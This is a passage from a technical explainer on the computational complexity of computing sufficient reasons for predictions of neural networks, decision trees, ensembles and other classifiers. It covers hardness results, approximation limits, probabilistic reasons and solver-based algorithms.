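| Additive model, simple curves or few values per feature | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Additive model, neural or boosted-tree curves, many values per feature | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, at most Δ₂ᵖ |

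**Continuous features.** When features can take any real value, a z that changes the prediction might need too many digits to serve as a short proof. Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid this with a technique from research on network verification. Their proof lists which ReLU units are active (return a positive number). The network is linear on the inputs that fit this list, so linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any of them changes the prediction. The problem is therefore no harder than for binary features.

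To show that it is also no easier, they have to prevent values such as 0.3 from breaking a subset that is sufficient for 0s and 1s. They add units that measure each feature's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, and connect them so that any positive distance produces the original class. Then only inputs consisting entirely of 0s and 1s can change the prediction, so the earlier proof applies. The result also covers sufficiency within a distance ε of x. The proof uses an ε greater than 1 so that the range includes every binary input, but scaling the features down gives the same result for a smaller ε.

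**Fixed fillers.** Checking a subset against one filler takes a single run of the network, yet choosing the subset remains NP-complete. Bassan, Eliav and Gur give a short proof from SAT. Take a formula φ that is false when all its variables are 1. (If it were true there, it would be satisfiable and there would be nothing to decide.) Define

f(z) = φ(z) OR (z1 AND z2 AND … AND zn),

explain the input of all 1s, and use all 0s as the filler. The prediction is 1, thanks to the part in brackets. Testing a subset S means running f with 1s on S and 0s elsewhere. If S leaves out any feature, the part in brackets is false, so S passes only if φ is true for that choice of values. A sufficient reason with at most n − 1 features therefore exists exactly when φ is satisfiable.

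This construction has a further consequence. It makes even subset-minimality hard to check, because the whole input is subset-minimal exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. Let φ be z1 AND NOT z2 AND NOT z3, for example. Removing any one feature from (1, 1, 1) changes the prediction to 0, so the deletion procedure stops at once with all three features. But removing the second and third together gives (1, 0, 0), for which f returns 1, so {z1} is sufficient. Single deletions are not a reliable guide here because, with a fixed filler, adding a feature can make a sufficient subset insufficient. (The same is true of random values, which also turn the check into a counting problem.)

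**Ensembles.** Checking is easy for a single decision tree or linear model but not for a vote among many of them, because a vote can compute any OR of terms. To compute Φ, let one small tree return 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, let another return 1 if x3 is 0, and let a third always return 1. The majority is 1 exactly when at least one of the first two trees returns 1, so it equals Φ. An OR of m terms needs m − 1 constant trees. Each tree has to test only one term, so it can be tiny, and Bassan, Amir and colleagues prove that ensembles remain hard to explain even when every member has a constant size. Their proof for the smallest reason also fixes a technical gap they found in earlier arguments about random forests.

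Reducing the number of ensemble members helps with trees but not with linear models. With only a few trees, one can go through every combination of one leaf per tree, so checking takes polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which is manageable, while 100 such trees have 10^200. Finding the smallest reason remains hard even with few trees, because it is already NP-complete for one.

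An ensemble of just two linear models is enough to make checking sufficiency hard. Suppose one model returns 1 if 3z1 + 5z2 + 6z3 is at least 10, and the other returns 1 if the same sum is at most 10. If a tied vote counts as 0, the ensemble returns 1 only when the sum is exactly 10. No choice of 0s and 1s gives that sum, so the prediction is always 0 and the empty set is sufficient. With many weights, deciding whether some choice reaches a given total is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. However, subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If both models have small whole-number weights, one can tabulate all the totals that the left-out features can produce, and checking becomes easy again.

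**Nearest neighbours.** A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new input the class of the closest one. Bassan, Eliav and Gur, citing work from 2025, list it among the simpler models for which researchers have looked for tractable explanations. In the basic version, features are binary and distance is the number of features that differ. A subset can be checked by copying the left-out features from each stored example of another class in turn and running the classifier on each mixed input. If none of these inputs changes the prediction, no other will, because moving a feature away from an example's value adds 1 to the distance from that example and at most 1 to the distance from any other, so it can't make that example the closest if it wasn't already.

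Choosing the subset is still hard. Suppose a bank's nearest-neighbour classifier stores one approved application with the value 0 for every feature and many rejected ones with exactly two 1s each, and ties go to approval. For an applicant with all 0s, a subset guarantees approval exactly when it contains at least one of the two features set to 1 in each rejected application. If each feature is a point and each rejected application is a line joining its two features, finding the smallest such subset is the vertex cover problem of finding the fewest points that touch every line. That problem is NP-complete, so for nearest neighbours, as for decision trees, the difficulty lies entirely in choosing the subset.

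**Additive models.** An additive model applies a separate curve to each feature, adds the results and returns 1 if the total reaches a threshold. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The same ranking method works for all additive models. If a feature's curve has the value 3 at the present input and −1 at its lowest point, leaving the feature out can lower the total by up to 4. The features with the largest possible drops go into the subset first.

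The remaining step is to find the lowest (or highest) point of each curve. If a feature has only a few possible values, one can try them all, whatever the curve is. If the curve is a spline, a smooth curve made from pieces of simple polynomials, one can find the point with calculus. But if each curve is itself a neural network or an ensemble of boosted trees, and the feature can take very many values, finding the lowest point of even one curve is hard. All the difficulty is then in checking whether a set of inputs is sufficient. An NP oracle could find the lowest points, and sorting would then give the smallest sufficient reason. The problem therefore stays within Δ₂ᵖ, the class of questions one can answer in polynomial time with such an oracle.

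Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz conclude from this that dividing a feature such as age into a few bands, as many additive models already do, moves the problem from the hard case to the easy one. The algorithm then runs in time proportional to the size of the model.

### What do these results assume?

The completeness theorems rest on no unproven assumptions, since their proofs only translate one problem into another. Concluding that no polynomial-time method exists does require an assumption. P ≠ NP is enough in every hard case above, because a polynomial-time method for any of these problems would imply P = NP. The problem is NP-complete for trees and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks, but showing that these classes differ requires the stronger assumption that NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ.

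For a decision tree, a single SAT formula of polynomial size can encode whether there is a sufficient reason with at most k features. No such translation exists for ReLU networks unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ, so exact methods for them usually call a solver repeatedly.

A third assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was stronger than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c greater than 0. 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which the formula is an AND of clauses and each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and so did Anthropic, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's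 algorithm takes 2^(Cn log log n / √log n) steps for some constant C. This grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive c, but faster than any polynomial, so P ≠ NP is unaffected. Earlier that month, in *Open No More* (2026) on the same blog, Fortnow judged that the hundreds of other new proofs OpenAI had released brought P versus NP no closer to being settled.

None of the theorems above relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or gives a lower bound on running time, so the hypothesis's refutation does not affect them. Some natural strengthenings would have relied on it. For example, the first reduction in this section turns a formula with n variables into a classifier with n + 1 features, so the hypothesis would have implied that checking a subset takes exponential time in the number of features for some networks. That argument no longer holds because the hypothesis has been refuted,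 but the reduction still proves coNP-hardness.

The hypothesis also implied a bound on searches for small subsets. Finding k mutually connected points in a graph of n points would take about n^k steps, so nobody could do much better than trying every group of k. A similar bound for sufficient reasons would now need a different basis. Fortnow stresses that this does not make such consequences false, but they are open questions again.

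The new algorithm does not give a faster way to check networks either. Translating a general network into 3-SAT requires additional variables for its internal units, and if there are many more units than features, the speedup disappears. Fortnow observes that translating other problems, such as the travelling salesman, also adds too many variables for the new result to help. More basically, the improvement begins only with formulas too large for any computer to store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm is an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

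### Hard problems and typical cases

Szeider's calculation is an extreme case of a general gap between complexity theory and practice. A hardness theorem for networks means that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method succeeds on all of them. The networks in the proofs encode logical formulas chosen for their difficulty. Training produces networks differently, and the theorems do not establish how often those networks are hard cases. Barceló and colleagues call this focus on the worst case a limitation of their analysis and suggest looking for properties that better predict difficulty in practice. Bassan, Eliav and Gur likewise note that their theorems do not directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods.

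Small problems can be easy whatever their class. Brute force was enough for the census records of Wang and colleagues, which have only 2,048 subsets of features. On MNIST digits, Ignatiev and colleagues could compute subset-minimal reasons but not smallest ones. They used 2019 solvers, so their result is weak evidence of where the limit lies today. It still fits the theory, because finding a subset-minimal reason takes at most one check per feature, while finding a smallest one also requires showing that every smaller subset fails.

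The same gap limits a broader use of these results. Barceló and colleagues propose to call one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its predictions fall into a lower complexity class. By this standard, linear models are more interpretable than ReLU networks, as is commonly believed, and for smallest sufficient reasons they are also more interpretable than decision trees. But the standard compares whole classes of models, regardless of the size of any particular model. A person can find the smallest reason for a ten-leaf tree's prediction with pencil and paper, yet the tree belongs to a harder class than a linear model with 10,000 weights. Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability. For someone explaining a particular model, the number of features and the time each check takes are likely to matter more than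 the complexity class.

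## Does accepting an approximate or probable answer make it easier?

Accepting an approximate or probable answer doesn't generally make a small sufficient reason fast to find, even though someone reading an explanation will hardly mind 12 features where 10 would be enough, or a few exceptions in a thousand. For models as expressive as neural networks, there are proofs that accepting a set much larger than the smallest one doesn't help in the worst case, and allowing exceptions creates a new difficulty. The fast methods with guarantees work only for special models or answer a somewhat different question.

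### A reason that is nearly the smallest

A method has approximation factor c if it always returns a sufficient reason with at most c times as many features as the smallest one. A factor of 1 means the answer is exact. If the smallest reason has at least one feature, returning all n input features gives factor n without any work, so a useful method needs a factor much smaller than n.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for probabilistic reasons, no polynomial-time method has factor n^(1−α) for any α above 0, unless P = NP. To see how little such a factor would promise, take an image of 784 pixels and α = 0.1, which gives a factor of about 400. If one pixel were sufficient, the method could return 400 pixels, and if the smallest reason had two, it could return the whole image. Yet no fast method can promise even this for networks in general. (Strictly, the theorem is about what happens as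 n grows, so it doesn't exclude a special method for images of exactly this size.)

The proof builds a classifier whose smallest reason is short if a given formula φ is satisfiable and very long if it isn't. For example, if φ has 10 variables and δ is 0.9, the proof replaces each variable with an AND of seven new features, then joins the result by OR to an AND of 10,000 further features. The input to explain is all 1s, so the long AND makes the prediction 1 whatever φ is.

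Fixing all seven features in a group sets that variable of φ to 1. Leaving them random nearly always sets it to 0, because all seven are 1 with probability only 1/128. If φ is satisfiable, we can therefore fix the groups for the variables that are 1 in a satisfying assignment and leave the others random. This takes at most 70 features and keeps the prediction with probability at least 1 − 10/128, or about 0.92. If φ is unsatisfiable, only the long AND can produce a 1. Leaving out one of its features halves the probability, so every sufficient reason needs all 10,000. A method that always came within a factor of 100 of the smallest size would return at most 7,000 features in the satisfiable case and at least 10,000 in the other, so we could tell from its answer whether φ is satisfiable. Lengthening the AND brings the factor this argument rules out closer to n.

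Similar bounds hold for other kinds of reason. Bassan, Eliav and Gur cover baseline and robust reasons for ReLU networks, and *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) covers probabilistic reasons for trees.

| Kind of reason | Model | Factor excluded, for every α > 0 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | logical circuit or ReLU network | n^(1−α) | P ≠ NP |
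| Baseline | ReLU network | n^(1−α) | P ≠ NP |
| Robust | ReLU network | n^(1/2−α) | P ≠ NP |
| Probabilistic | decision tree | n^(1−α) | SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm |

The robust bound covers only smaller approximation factors, but the hardness is no weaker, since reaching such a factor is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. For 784 pixels the square root is 28, so a method with that factor could return 560 pixels when 20 were enough.

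The result for decision trees is perhaps the most surprising, because trees are considered easy to interpret. The construction from SAT doesn't work for them. One can find an input that a tree maps to 1 by looking for a leaf labelled 1, so a small tree can't encode a hard formula. Kozachinskiy starts instead from a puzzle in which each clause lists k variables, exactly one of which must be 1. It is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles with a full solution from puzzles in which no assignment satisfies more than half of the clauses. A tree can use a few random features to pick a clause and then test only that clause. Its probability of returning 1 can then be slightly higher if the puzzle has a solution, and repeating the test on many independent copies makes this difference large.

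For a tree with 10,000 features and a threshold of 3/4, the theorem's first case is that some set of ten features keeps the prediction with probability at least 3/4. The second is that every set that keeps it with probability at least 1/4 has at least 9,990 features. As the number of features grows, no polynomial-time method can reliably tell the two cases apart.

The repetition makes the tree quasi-polynomial in size, roughly 2^((log m)²) for m clauses, which grows faster than any fixed power of m. Kozachinskiy therefore has to assume that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

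The smallest reason without exceptions is much easier to approximate for decision trees. It is the smallest set containing at least one feature from every list, with one list for each leaf of another class. A greedy rule repeatedly takes the feature that appears in the most uncovered lists. In the earlier example with the lists {1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}, it takes feature 2 and then feature 1, which together form the smallest reason. By a classical theorem, the greedy set is at most 1 + ln m times as large as the smallest, where m is the number of lists, or about 8 times as large for 1,000 lists. So for decision trees, allowing exceptions makes a good approximation harder to find.

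### Counting the exceptions

With a threshold δ below 1, a single mixed input that changes the prediction no longer disqualifies a subset. The check becomes a counting problem, because it has to determine whether enough of the mixed inputs keep the prediction.

Questions of this type, such as whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true, belong to the class PP. NP^PP is the class of questions in NP given an oracle for PP, so a "yes" has a short proof that one can check with the oracle's help. Here the proof is the subset S, and the oracle counts the exceptions. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether at most k features are enough is NP^PP-complete for every fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1.

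The hardness proof starts from a problem called E-Maj-Sat, which asks whether we can choose values for the first k variables of a formula so that most assignments to the remaining variables make it true. When we explain a prediction, the input already sets every feature's value, so we can only choose which features to fix. The proof therefore gives each of the first k variables a second copy. The original, u, is 0 in the input, and the copy, v, is 1. Fixing u then stands for choosing 0, and fixing v for choosing 1.

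This works only if cases where the two copies disagree can't affect the majority. An extra random feature, t, ensures this by reversing the output half the time in those cases, so they yield as many 1s as 0s.

In the formula "u OR r", we choose u, and r is random. Setting u to 1 makes the formula always true, while setting it to 0 makes it true exactly half the time, so only 1 gives a majority. In the classifier, fixing v at 1 leaves its copy u random. Half the time u is also 1 and the output is 1. Otherwise the copies disagree and the output is 1 with probability 1/2, which brings the total to 3/4. Fixing u at 0 gives only 1/2. Further steps make it useless to fix any other features and move the threshold from one half to δ.

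Allowing exceptions does not make the problem easier in terms of complexity classes. Toda's theorem implies that every problem in Σ₂ᵖ can be solved in polynomial time with a PP oracle, so NP^PP contains Σ₂ᵖ, the class for which the version without exceptions is complete.

### What sampling can and cannot do

Much of the difficulty in PP comes from probabilities very close to the threshold δ. With 100 free binary features, the true probability can fall short of δ by 1 in 2^100. No practical number of random tests would detect that difference, and no user would care about it. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore introduce a gap γ. A method must accept a subset whose probability is at least δ and reject one whose probability is below δ − γ, but it may give either answer in between.

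With this gap, it is enough to fix S, draw the left-out features at random 2 ln 3/γ² times (rounded up), and accept if the share of runs that keep the prediction is at least δ − γ/2. The verdict is right with probability at least 2/3. This takes 879 runs of the model for γ = 0.05 and 21,973 for γ = 0.01. Increasing the 879 runs to 11,053 reduces the chance of an error to one in a million. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of features.

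The class of questions that a fast randomised method can answer in this way is called BPP, and the gap lowers the whole problem from NP^PP to NP^BPP. The search over subsets remains, and the gap doesn't make it easier. The bound of n^(1−α) still holds with any γ smaller than δ. The construction with 10,000 extra features shows why. If φ is unsatisfiable, every subset that leaves out one of those features keeps the prediction with probability at most 1/2, well below the required 0.9. Sampling would easily reject any one of these subsets, but there are far too many to try.

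A user can thus check a proposed subset with little computation, at least under a distribution that is easy to sample from, but has no comparable way to check a claim that no much smaller subset would suffice.

### Fixing one more feature can lower the probability

If no exceptions are allowed, deleting features one at a time leads to a subset-minimal reason. This can fail with a threshold below 1, because adding a feature to a sufficient reason can then make it insufficient.

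Consider two features that each take the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The classifier returns 1 at (0, 0) and wherever both features are nonzero, and 0 otherwise:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 | x2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x1 = 0** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **x1 = 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **x1 = 2** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

We want to explain the prediction 1 at (0, 0) with δ = 0.5. With both features fixed, the probability of a 1 is 1. Fixing only x1 at 0 leaves the top row, where one value in three is a 1, so the probability is 1/3. Fixing only x2 also gives 1/3. With nothing fixed, five of the nine inputs give a 1, so the probability is 5/9.

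The empty set is therefore sufficient, but deleting one feature at a time never reaches it. The procedure starts from {x1, x2}, and removing either feature lowers the probability to 1/3, so it stops and returns both. This answer isn't subset-minimal, but discovering that requires removing both features at once, and with many features there may be no indication of which group to remove.

The effect can also arise in ordinary classifiers. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a model that distinguishes cats from dogs, given an image that contains both. If the model answers "cat", fixing the cat's pixels makes that answer more likely, but fixing the dog's pixels too makes it less likely.

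*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives an example of the same failure in a tree with three binary features. As a general consequence, no polynomial-time method can find a subset-minimal probabilistic reason for every tree and every δ, unless P = NP. The hard part is searching for the subset, which was easy for subset-minimal reasons in trees when no exceptions were allowed. Computing the probability for a given S is still easy. If the path to a leaf agrees with x on S and tests three features outside S, exactly one eighth of the mixed inputs reach that leaf. Adding up these shares over the leaves with the right class gives the probability.

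The proof uses a tree that picks one of many two-variable clauses at random and tests it, so the probability of a 1 is the expected share of satisfied clauses. Deciding whether we can free some of the fixed variables without lowering this share is already NP-hard. The theorem treats the threshold δ as part of the problem's input, and the paper leaves open whether the task is still hard when δ is fixed, say at 0.95. Finding the smallest reason, by contrast, is hard for every fixed δ.

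Two restrictions on the tree help. One is that every subtree shares at most a constant number of features with the rest of the tree. An algorithm can then work upwards from the leaves, recording for each subtree the best probability for each number of fixed features and each choice of which shared features to fix. This finds even the smallest reason in polynomial time.

The other restriction is that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. A loan model might have this property if each feature records something in the applicant's favour, such as a steady job. One-at-a-time deletion then works again. Suppose the prediction is 1 and some smaller subset of S is also sufficient. Then at least one of the superfluous features can be deleted on its own. If one of them has the value 0, freeing it can't lower the probability. If they all have the value 1, freeing them one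 by one never raises the probability, and since it is still at least δ when all of them are free, it must be at least δ after the first. This argument covers any model of this kind for which counting is easy, but deletion finds a subset-minimal reason, which is not necessarily the smallest.

### Small reasons for most inputs

The hardness theorems apply to methods that must succeed on every input. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) relax this requirement and give a polynomial-time method that works with any model, using only its outputs. It assumes binary features and uniformly random inputs. For most such inputs, it returns a subset of features that keeps the prediction with probability at least 1 − ε. If the smallest reason that always fixes the prediction is small on average over all inputs, the returned subsets are small too, however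 many features the model has. The method avoids the hardness theorems because it doesn't guarantee a subset close in size to the smallest reason for the particular input.

The method follows one path through a decision tree that imitates the model. The full tree might be too large to build, but explaining x requires only the path that x takes. At each step, the method chooses the feature that most reduces the model's sensitivity to noise and fixes it at its value in x. At the end, it checks the subset of fixed features by sampling and reports failure if the subset doesn't pass.

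Sensitivity to noise is a better guide to which features to fix than the immediate gain in probability. Suppose a model with 1,000 features returns 1 exactly when two of them, xi and xj, differ. Fixing either one alone leaves the probability at 1/2, just as fixing an irrelevant feature does. A method that picks the feature with the largest immediate gain, as Anchors does, therefore can't distinguish xi and xj from the rest, and may add all 998 irrelevant features. A noise test instead redraws each unfixed feature at random with probability 0.1 and measures how often the output changes. With nothing fixed, it changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing xi or xj reduces this to 5%, while fixing any other feature leaves it at 9.5%, so the test finds the right pair.

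The guarantee has limited practical value. Combining the bounds in the proof gives a size that grows with the sixth power of the average and at least the 27th power of 1/ε. For ε = 0.1, the second factor is at least 10^27, which is more features than any model has. The method may do far better than its bound, as it does for the pair xi and xj, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The theorem also assumes uniformly distributed inputs, which is unrealistic for images. A uniformly random image looks like television static, so every real photograph could belong to the small share of inputs on which the method is allowed to fail. Blanc and colleagues name binary features and the uniform distribution as their main limitation, though they don't believe that such guarantees inherently require either.

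### Linear models with a flexible threshold

For linear models, ranking the features is enough to find a smallest sufficient reason. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, show that ranking still works when exceptions are allowed, provided that the left-out features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each feature is scored by how far changing it would move the total towards the other class. For every k, fixing the k highest-scoring features makes the prediction at least as likely to hold as fixing any other k features.

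Take the weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), a threshold of 5 for the total, and the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The total is 6, so the prediction is 1. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1, so we fix x1 first, then x3, then x4:

| Features fixed | Probability of keeping the prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| x1 | 1/2 |
| x1, x3 | 7/8 |
| x1, x3, x4 | 1 |

For δ = 0.8, the smallest reason is {x1, x3}. With n features there are only n + 1 subsets to consider, one for each size.

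The difficulty here is computing the probabilities. Computing them exactly for a linear model is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, and sampling is unreliable when a probability is very close to the threshold. If δ is exactly 7/8 in the example, no number of samples will show for certain that {x1, x3} reaches it. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the threshold at random between δ − ε and δ + ε. The new threshold is unlikely to be very close to any of the n + 1 probabilities, so sampling is usually enough to determine which side of it each one is on. With high probability, the result is a smallest reason for a threshold within ε of the one requested. The running time is nearly proportional to the number of features and polynomial in 1/ε.

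This seems reasonable, since hardly anyone who asks for 95% would object to 94.9%. A bank that must not overstate its guarantee can aim slightly above 95% so that no value in the range falls below it. Allowing exceptions can also make a reason much smaller. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a model with 1,000 features, one with a weight of 1,000 and the rest with a weight of 1. The model returns 1 if the weighted total is at least 1,250. For the input of all 1s, a reason without exceptions needs 251 features, but fixing only the heavy feature keeps the prediction with probability above 0.999999.

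The same flexibility about δ doesn't make the problem easier for decision trees, because the gap between the two probabilities in Kozachinskiy's theorem is too wide for a small shift in the threshold to matter.

### Averaging over all inputs

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz look for one subset that works well for the model as a whole. They call it a global reason, in contrast to a local reason for a single prediction. S qualifies if the probability of keeping the prediction, averaged over inputs x drawn from the data distribution D, is at least δ:

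average over x of Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S] ≥ δ.

The formula measures how often two inputs, x and z, get the same class when we draw x first and then draw z from the inputs that agree with x on S.

Unlike the probability for a single input, this average never falls when we fix another feature. In the three-by-three example, it is 41/81, or about 0.51, with nothing fixed. Fixing x1 lowers the probability for three of the nine inputs, including (0, 0), but raises it for the other six. The average rises to 5/9, or about 0.56. Fixing both features raises the average to 1.

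The general proof is short for two classes and binary features. Among all inputs that share the same values on S, let g be the proportion in class 1. Two random members of this group have the same class with probability g² + (1 − g)². Fixing another feature splits the group into two parts. If their shares of the group are p and 1 − p, and their proportions of class 1 are g1 and g0, the average of this probability over the parts, weighted by their shares, is higher by 2p(1 − p)(g1 − g0)², which can't be negative. Bassan, Huang and Katz extend this to any number of classes, continuous features and every distribution.

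Deleting features one at a time therefore gives a subset-minimal global reason whenever the average is easy to compute. This is the case for decision trees with independent features, and for any model, including neural networks, if D is a list of stored inputs. Even with such a list, finding a subset-minimal reason for a single prediction remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

But a stored list has the same weakness as conditional sampling from a dataset. If a few features are enough to tell all the rows apart, each x matches only itself and the average is 1. Those features then count as a reason whether or not the model uses them. Sixteen binary features can in principle separate 65,536 rows, more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST.

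A greedy method has an approximation guarantee for the smallest global reason. It starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that raises the average most. If features are independent under D, a feature raises the average at least as much when added later as when added earlier. The approximation factor depends on how much larger the later increase can be. In the example, x1 raises the average by 4/81 when added first and by 36/81 when added last, nine times as much. For the model that compares xi with xj, adding the first of the two raises the average by nothing and adding the second raises it by 1/2, so the guarantee gives no useful bound.

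The theorem for networks also assumes both a stored dataset and independent features, which rarely occur together. If the features in a dataset are exactly independent, every combination of their values must occur in it. With 20 binary features that each take both values, this requires at least 2^20 rows, or about a million. The deletion result avoids this problem because it doesn't assume independence.

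A global reason also can't replace an explanation of a particular prediction. In the example, {x1} is a global reason at δ = 0.55, but at (0, 0), fixing x1 keeps the prediction only a third of the time.

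## How are guaranteed reasons computed, and for how large a model?

Most programs that compute guaranteed reasons for neural networks aim for subset-minimal ones. They delete features from the input one at a time or in batches, and call a solver or verifier to check each deletion. For networks with a few dozen units, this can take well under a minute. For a network with about 17 million parameters, it takes more than an hour per image, and the result is proven sufficient but not proven minimal.

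### Deleting features one at a time

The deletion algorithm, in the form that Ignatiev and colleagues use, works as follows:

1. Let S be the set of all features.
2. Take a feature i that has not had its turn, and ask whether the prediction can change when only the other features in S are fixed.
3. If it can't, remove i from S. If it can, keep i for good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had its turn, then return S.

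For Φ = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3) at the input (1, 1, 0), the result depends on the order:

| Order | First check | Second check | Third check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 | no change possible, remove x3 | (0, 1, 1) gives 0, keep x1 | (1, 0, 1) gives 0, keep x2 | {x1, x2} |
| x1, x2, x3 | no change possible, remove x1 | no change possible, remove x2 | (0, 0, 1) gives 0, keep x3 | {x3} |

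Every order that doesn't begin with x3 ends in {x3}.

The result is always sufficient, because a feature leaves S only after a proof that the rest still fix the prediction. It is also subset-minimal, for the same reason as with decision trees: if freeing a feature could change the prediction once, it still can later, when fewer features are fixed. One check per feature is therefore enough, which makes n checks in all. (This doesn't carry over to fixed fillers or random values.)

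Each check on a network is hard in the worst case, so the algorithm uses a solver built for such problems. Ignatiev and colleagues write the network as a mixed integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Only the ReLU units aren't linear. For a unit whose weighted sum is v, they add two variables y and s that can't be negative, require v = y − s, and add a 0-or-1 switch that forces one of the two to be 0. This makes y the unit's output. For example, v = 3 gives y = 3 and s = 0, and v = −2 gives y = 0 and s = 2. They then fix the features in S at their values in x and require the network to predict a different class. If the solver proves that no solution exists, S is sufficient. If it finds one, the solution is an input that matches x on S but gets a different prediction.

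Computing a reason this way took less than a second on average for networks with 10 to 20 hidden units and data with 9 to 32 features. For MNIST digits, with 784 pixels, it took about 53 seconds. A different kind of solver, for satisfiability modulo theories, did not find a reason for any digit within an hour.

The order of deletion also affects how a reason looks. When the algorithm worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, the reasons for a 1 and a 3 consisted of the lower part of the image, because it tried to delete the upper pixels while nearly all the others were still fixed. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest starting far from the centre, or with the dark pixels, to get reasons that people find more natural. All of these reasons are equally valid, so a reason that contains only the lower half of a digit doesn't show that the network ignores the upper half.

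### Using counterexamples to find a smallest reason

Deleting features in a fixed order can't guarantee a smallest reason, since an order that works for one input may not work for another. The usual exact method instead collects sets of features whose change can flip the prediction. A subset-minimal set of this kind is called a contrastive reason. Starting from (1, 1, 0), Φ falls to 0 only if x3 becomes 1 and at least one of x1 and x2 becomes 0, so the contrastive reasons are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}.

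A subset S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. If S shares no feature with some contrastive reason, all of that reason's features are free to change, and the prediction can flip. Conversely, if S isn't sufficient, some input z agrees with x on S but gets a different prediction. The features where z differs from x contain a contrastive reason, and none of them are in S.

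A set that shares a feature with every set in a collection is called a hitting set. The subset-minimal sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons. Here the contrastive reasons are {x3} and {x1, x2}, so the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. The reverse also holds, so the contrastive reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal sufficient reasons. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this duality for classifiers using known results about inconsistent formulas. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a case in which features 2 and 3 can each flip the prediction alone, so the only subset-minimal sufficient reason is {2, 3}.

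As a consequence, a feature belongs to some subset-minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive reason, which is a theorem in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022). In the college example of Darwiche and Hirth, hometown (R) appears in some of Robin's sufficient reasons but not all, so it must also appear in a contrastive reason. One such reason is {F, R}. The college would have rejected Robin if he had applied before and had come from a poorer town, but neither change alone would have been enough.

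For a decision tree, one can read the sets to hit from the leaves. A network may have far too many contrastive reasons to list, so Ignatiev and colleagues collect the sets only as they need them. Their loop finds a smallest set h that hits everything collected so far and checks whether h is sufficient. If it isn't, the solver returns an input that changes the prediction, and the features on which that input differs from x become a new set to hit. For Φ, one possible run is:

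| Smallest hitting set h | Input that changes the prediction | New set to hit |
|---|---|---|
| empty | (0, 0, 1) | {x1, x2, x3} |
| {x1} | (1, 0, 1) | {x2, x3} |
| {x2} | (0, 1, 1) | {x1, x3} |
| {x3} | none | – |

The loop stops with {x3}. This is a smallest sufficient reason because every sufficient reason must hit all the collected sets, and no set smaller than h does. The size of h is therefore a lower bound on the size of any sufficient reason at every stage. If the loop runs out of time when h has 40 features, no sufficient reason has fewer than 40.

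Finding a smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimisation solvers can do it in practice, and that this approach is often faster than searching for a smallest reason directly. The loop may still need exponentially many rounds.

Ignatiev and colleagues ran both algorithms on 12 datasets, with a limit of half an hour per dataset. Deletion finished on all 12, and the hitting-set loop finished on nine. On those nine, the smallest reasons were on average 0.1 to 2 features shorter than those found by deletion. For the votes of members of Congress, the average length fell from 4.6 votes to 3.5, and the time rose from 0.13 to 0.25 seconds. For hepatitis patients, the average length fell from 11.4 features to 9.4, but the time rose from 0.06 to 2.9 seconds. Ignatiev and colleagues call the overall advantage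 of smallest reasons "questionable". That is fair for these nine datasets, but they exclude the three hardest, and the gaps are much larger for other models.

### Verifiers, ordering and binary search

Later systems replace the general solver with a verifier, and usually let each left-out feature change by at most ε. Most verifiers use branch and bound. They first calculate a range for every unit in the network. If these ranges show that the predicted class always has the highest score, the check is complete. If not, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, with some ReLU unit active or inactive, and calculates the ranges again for each.

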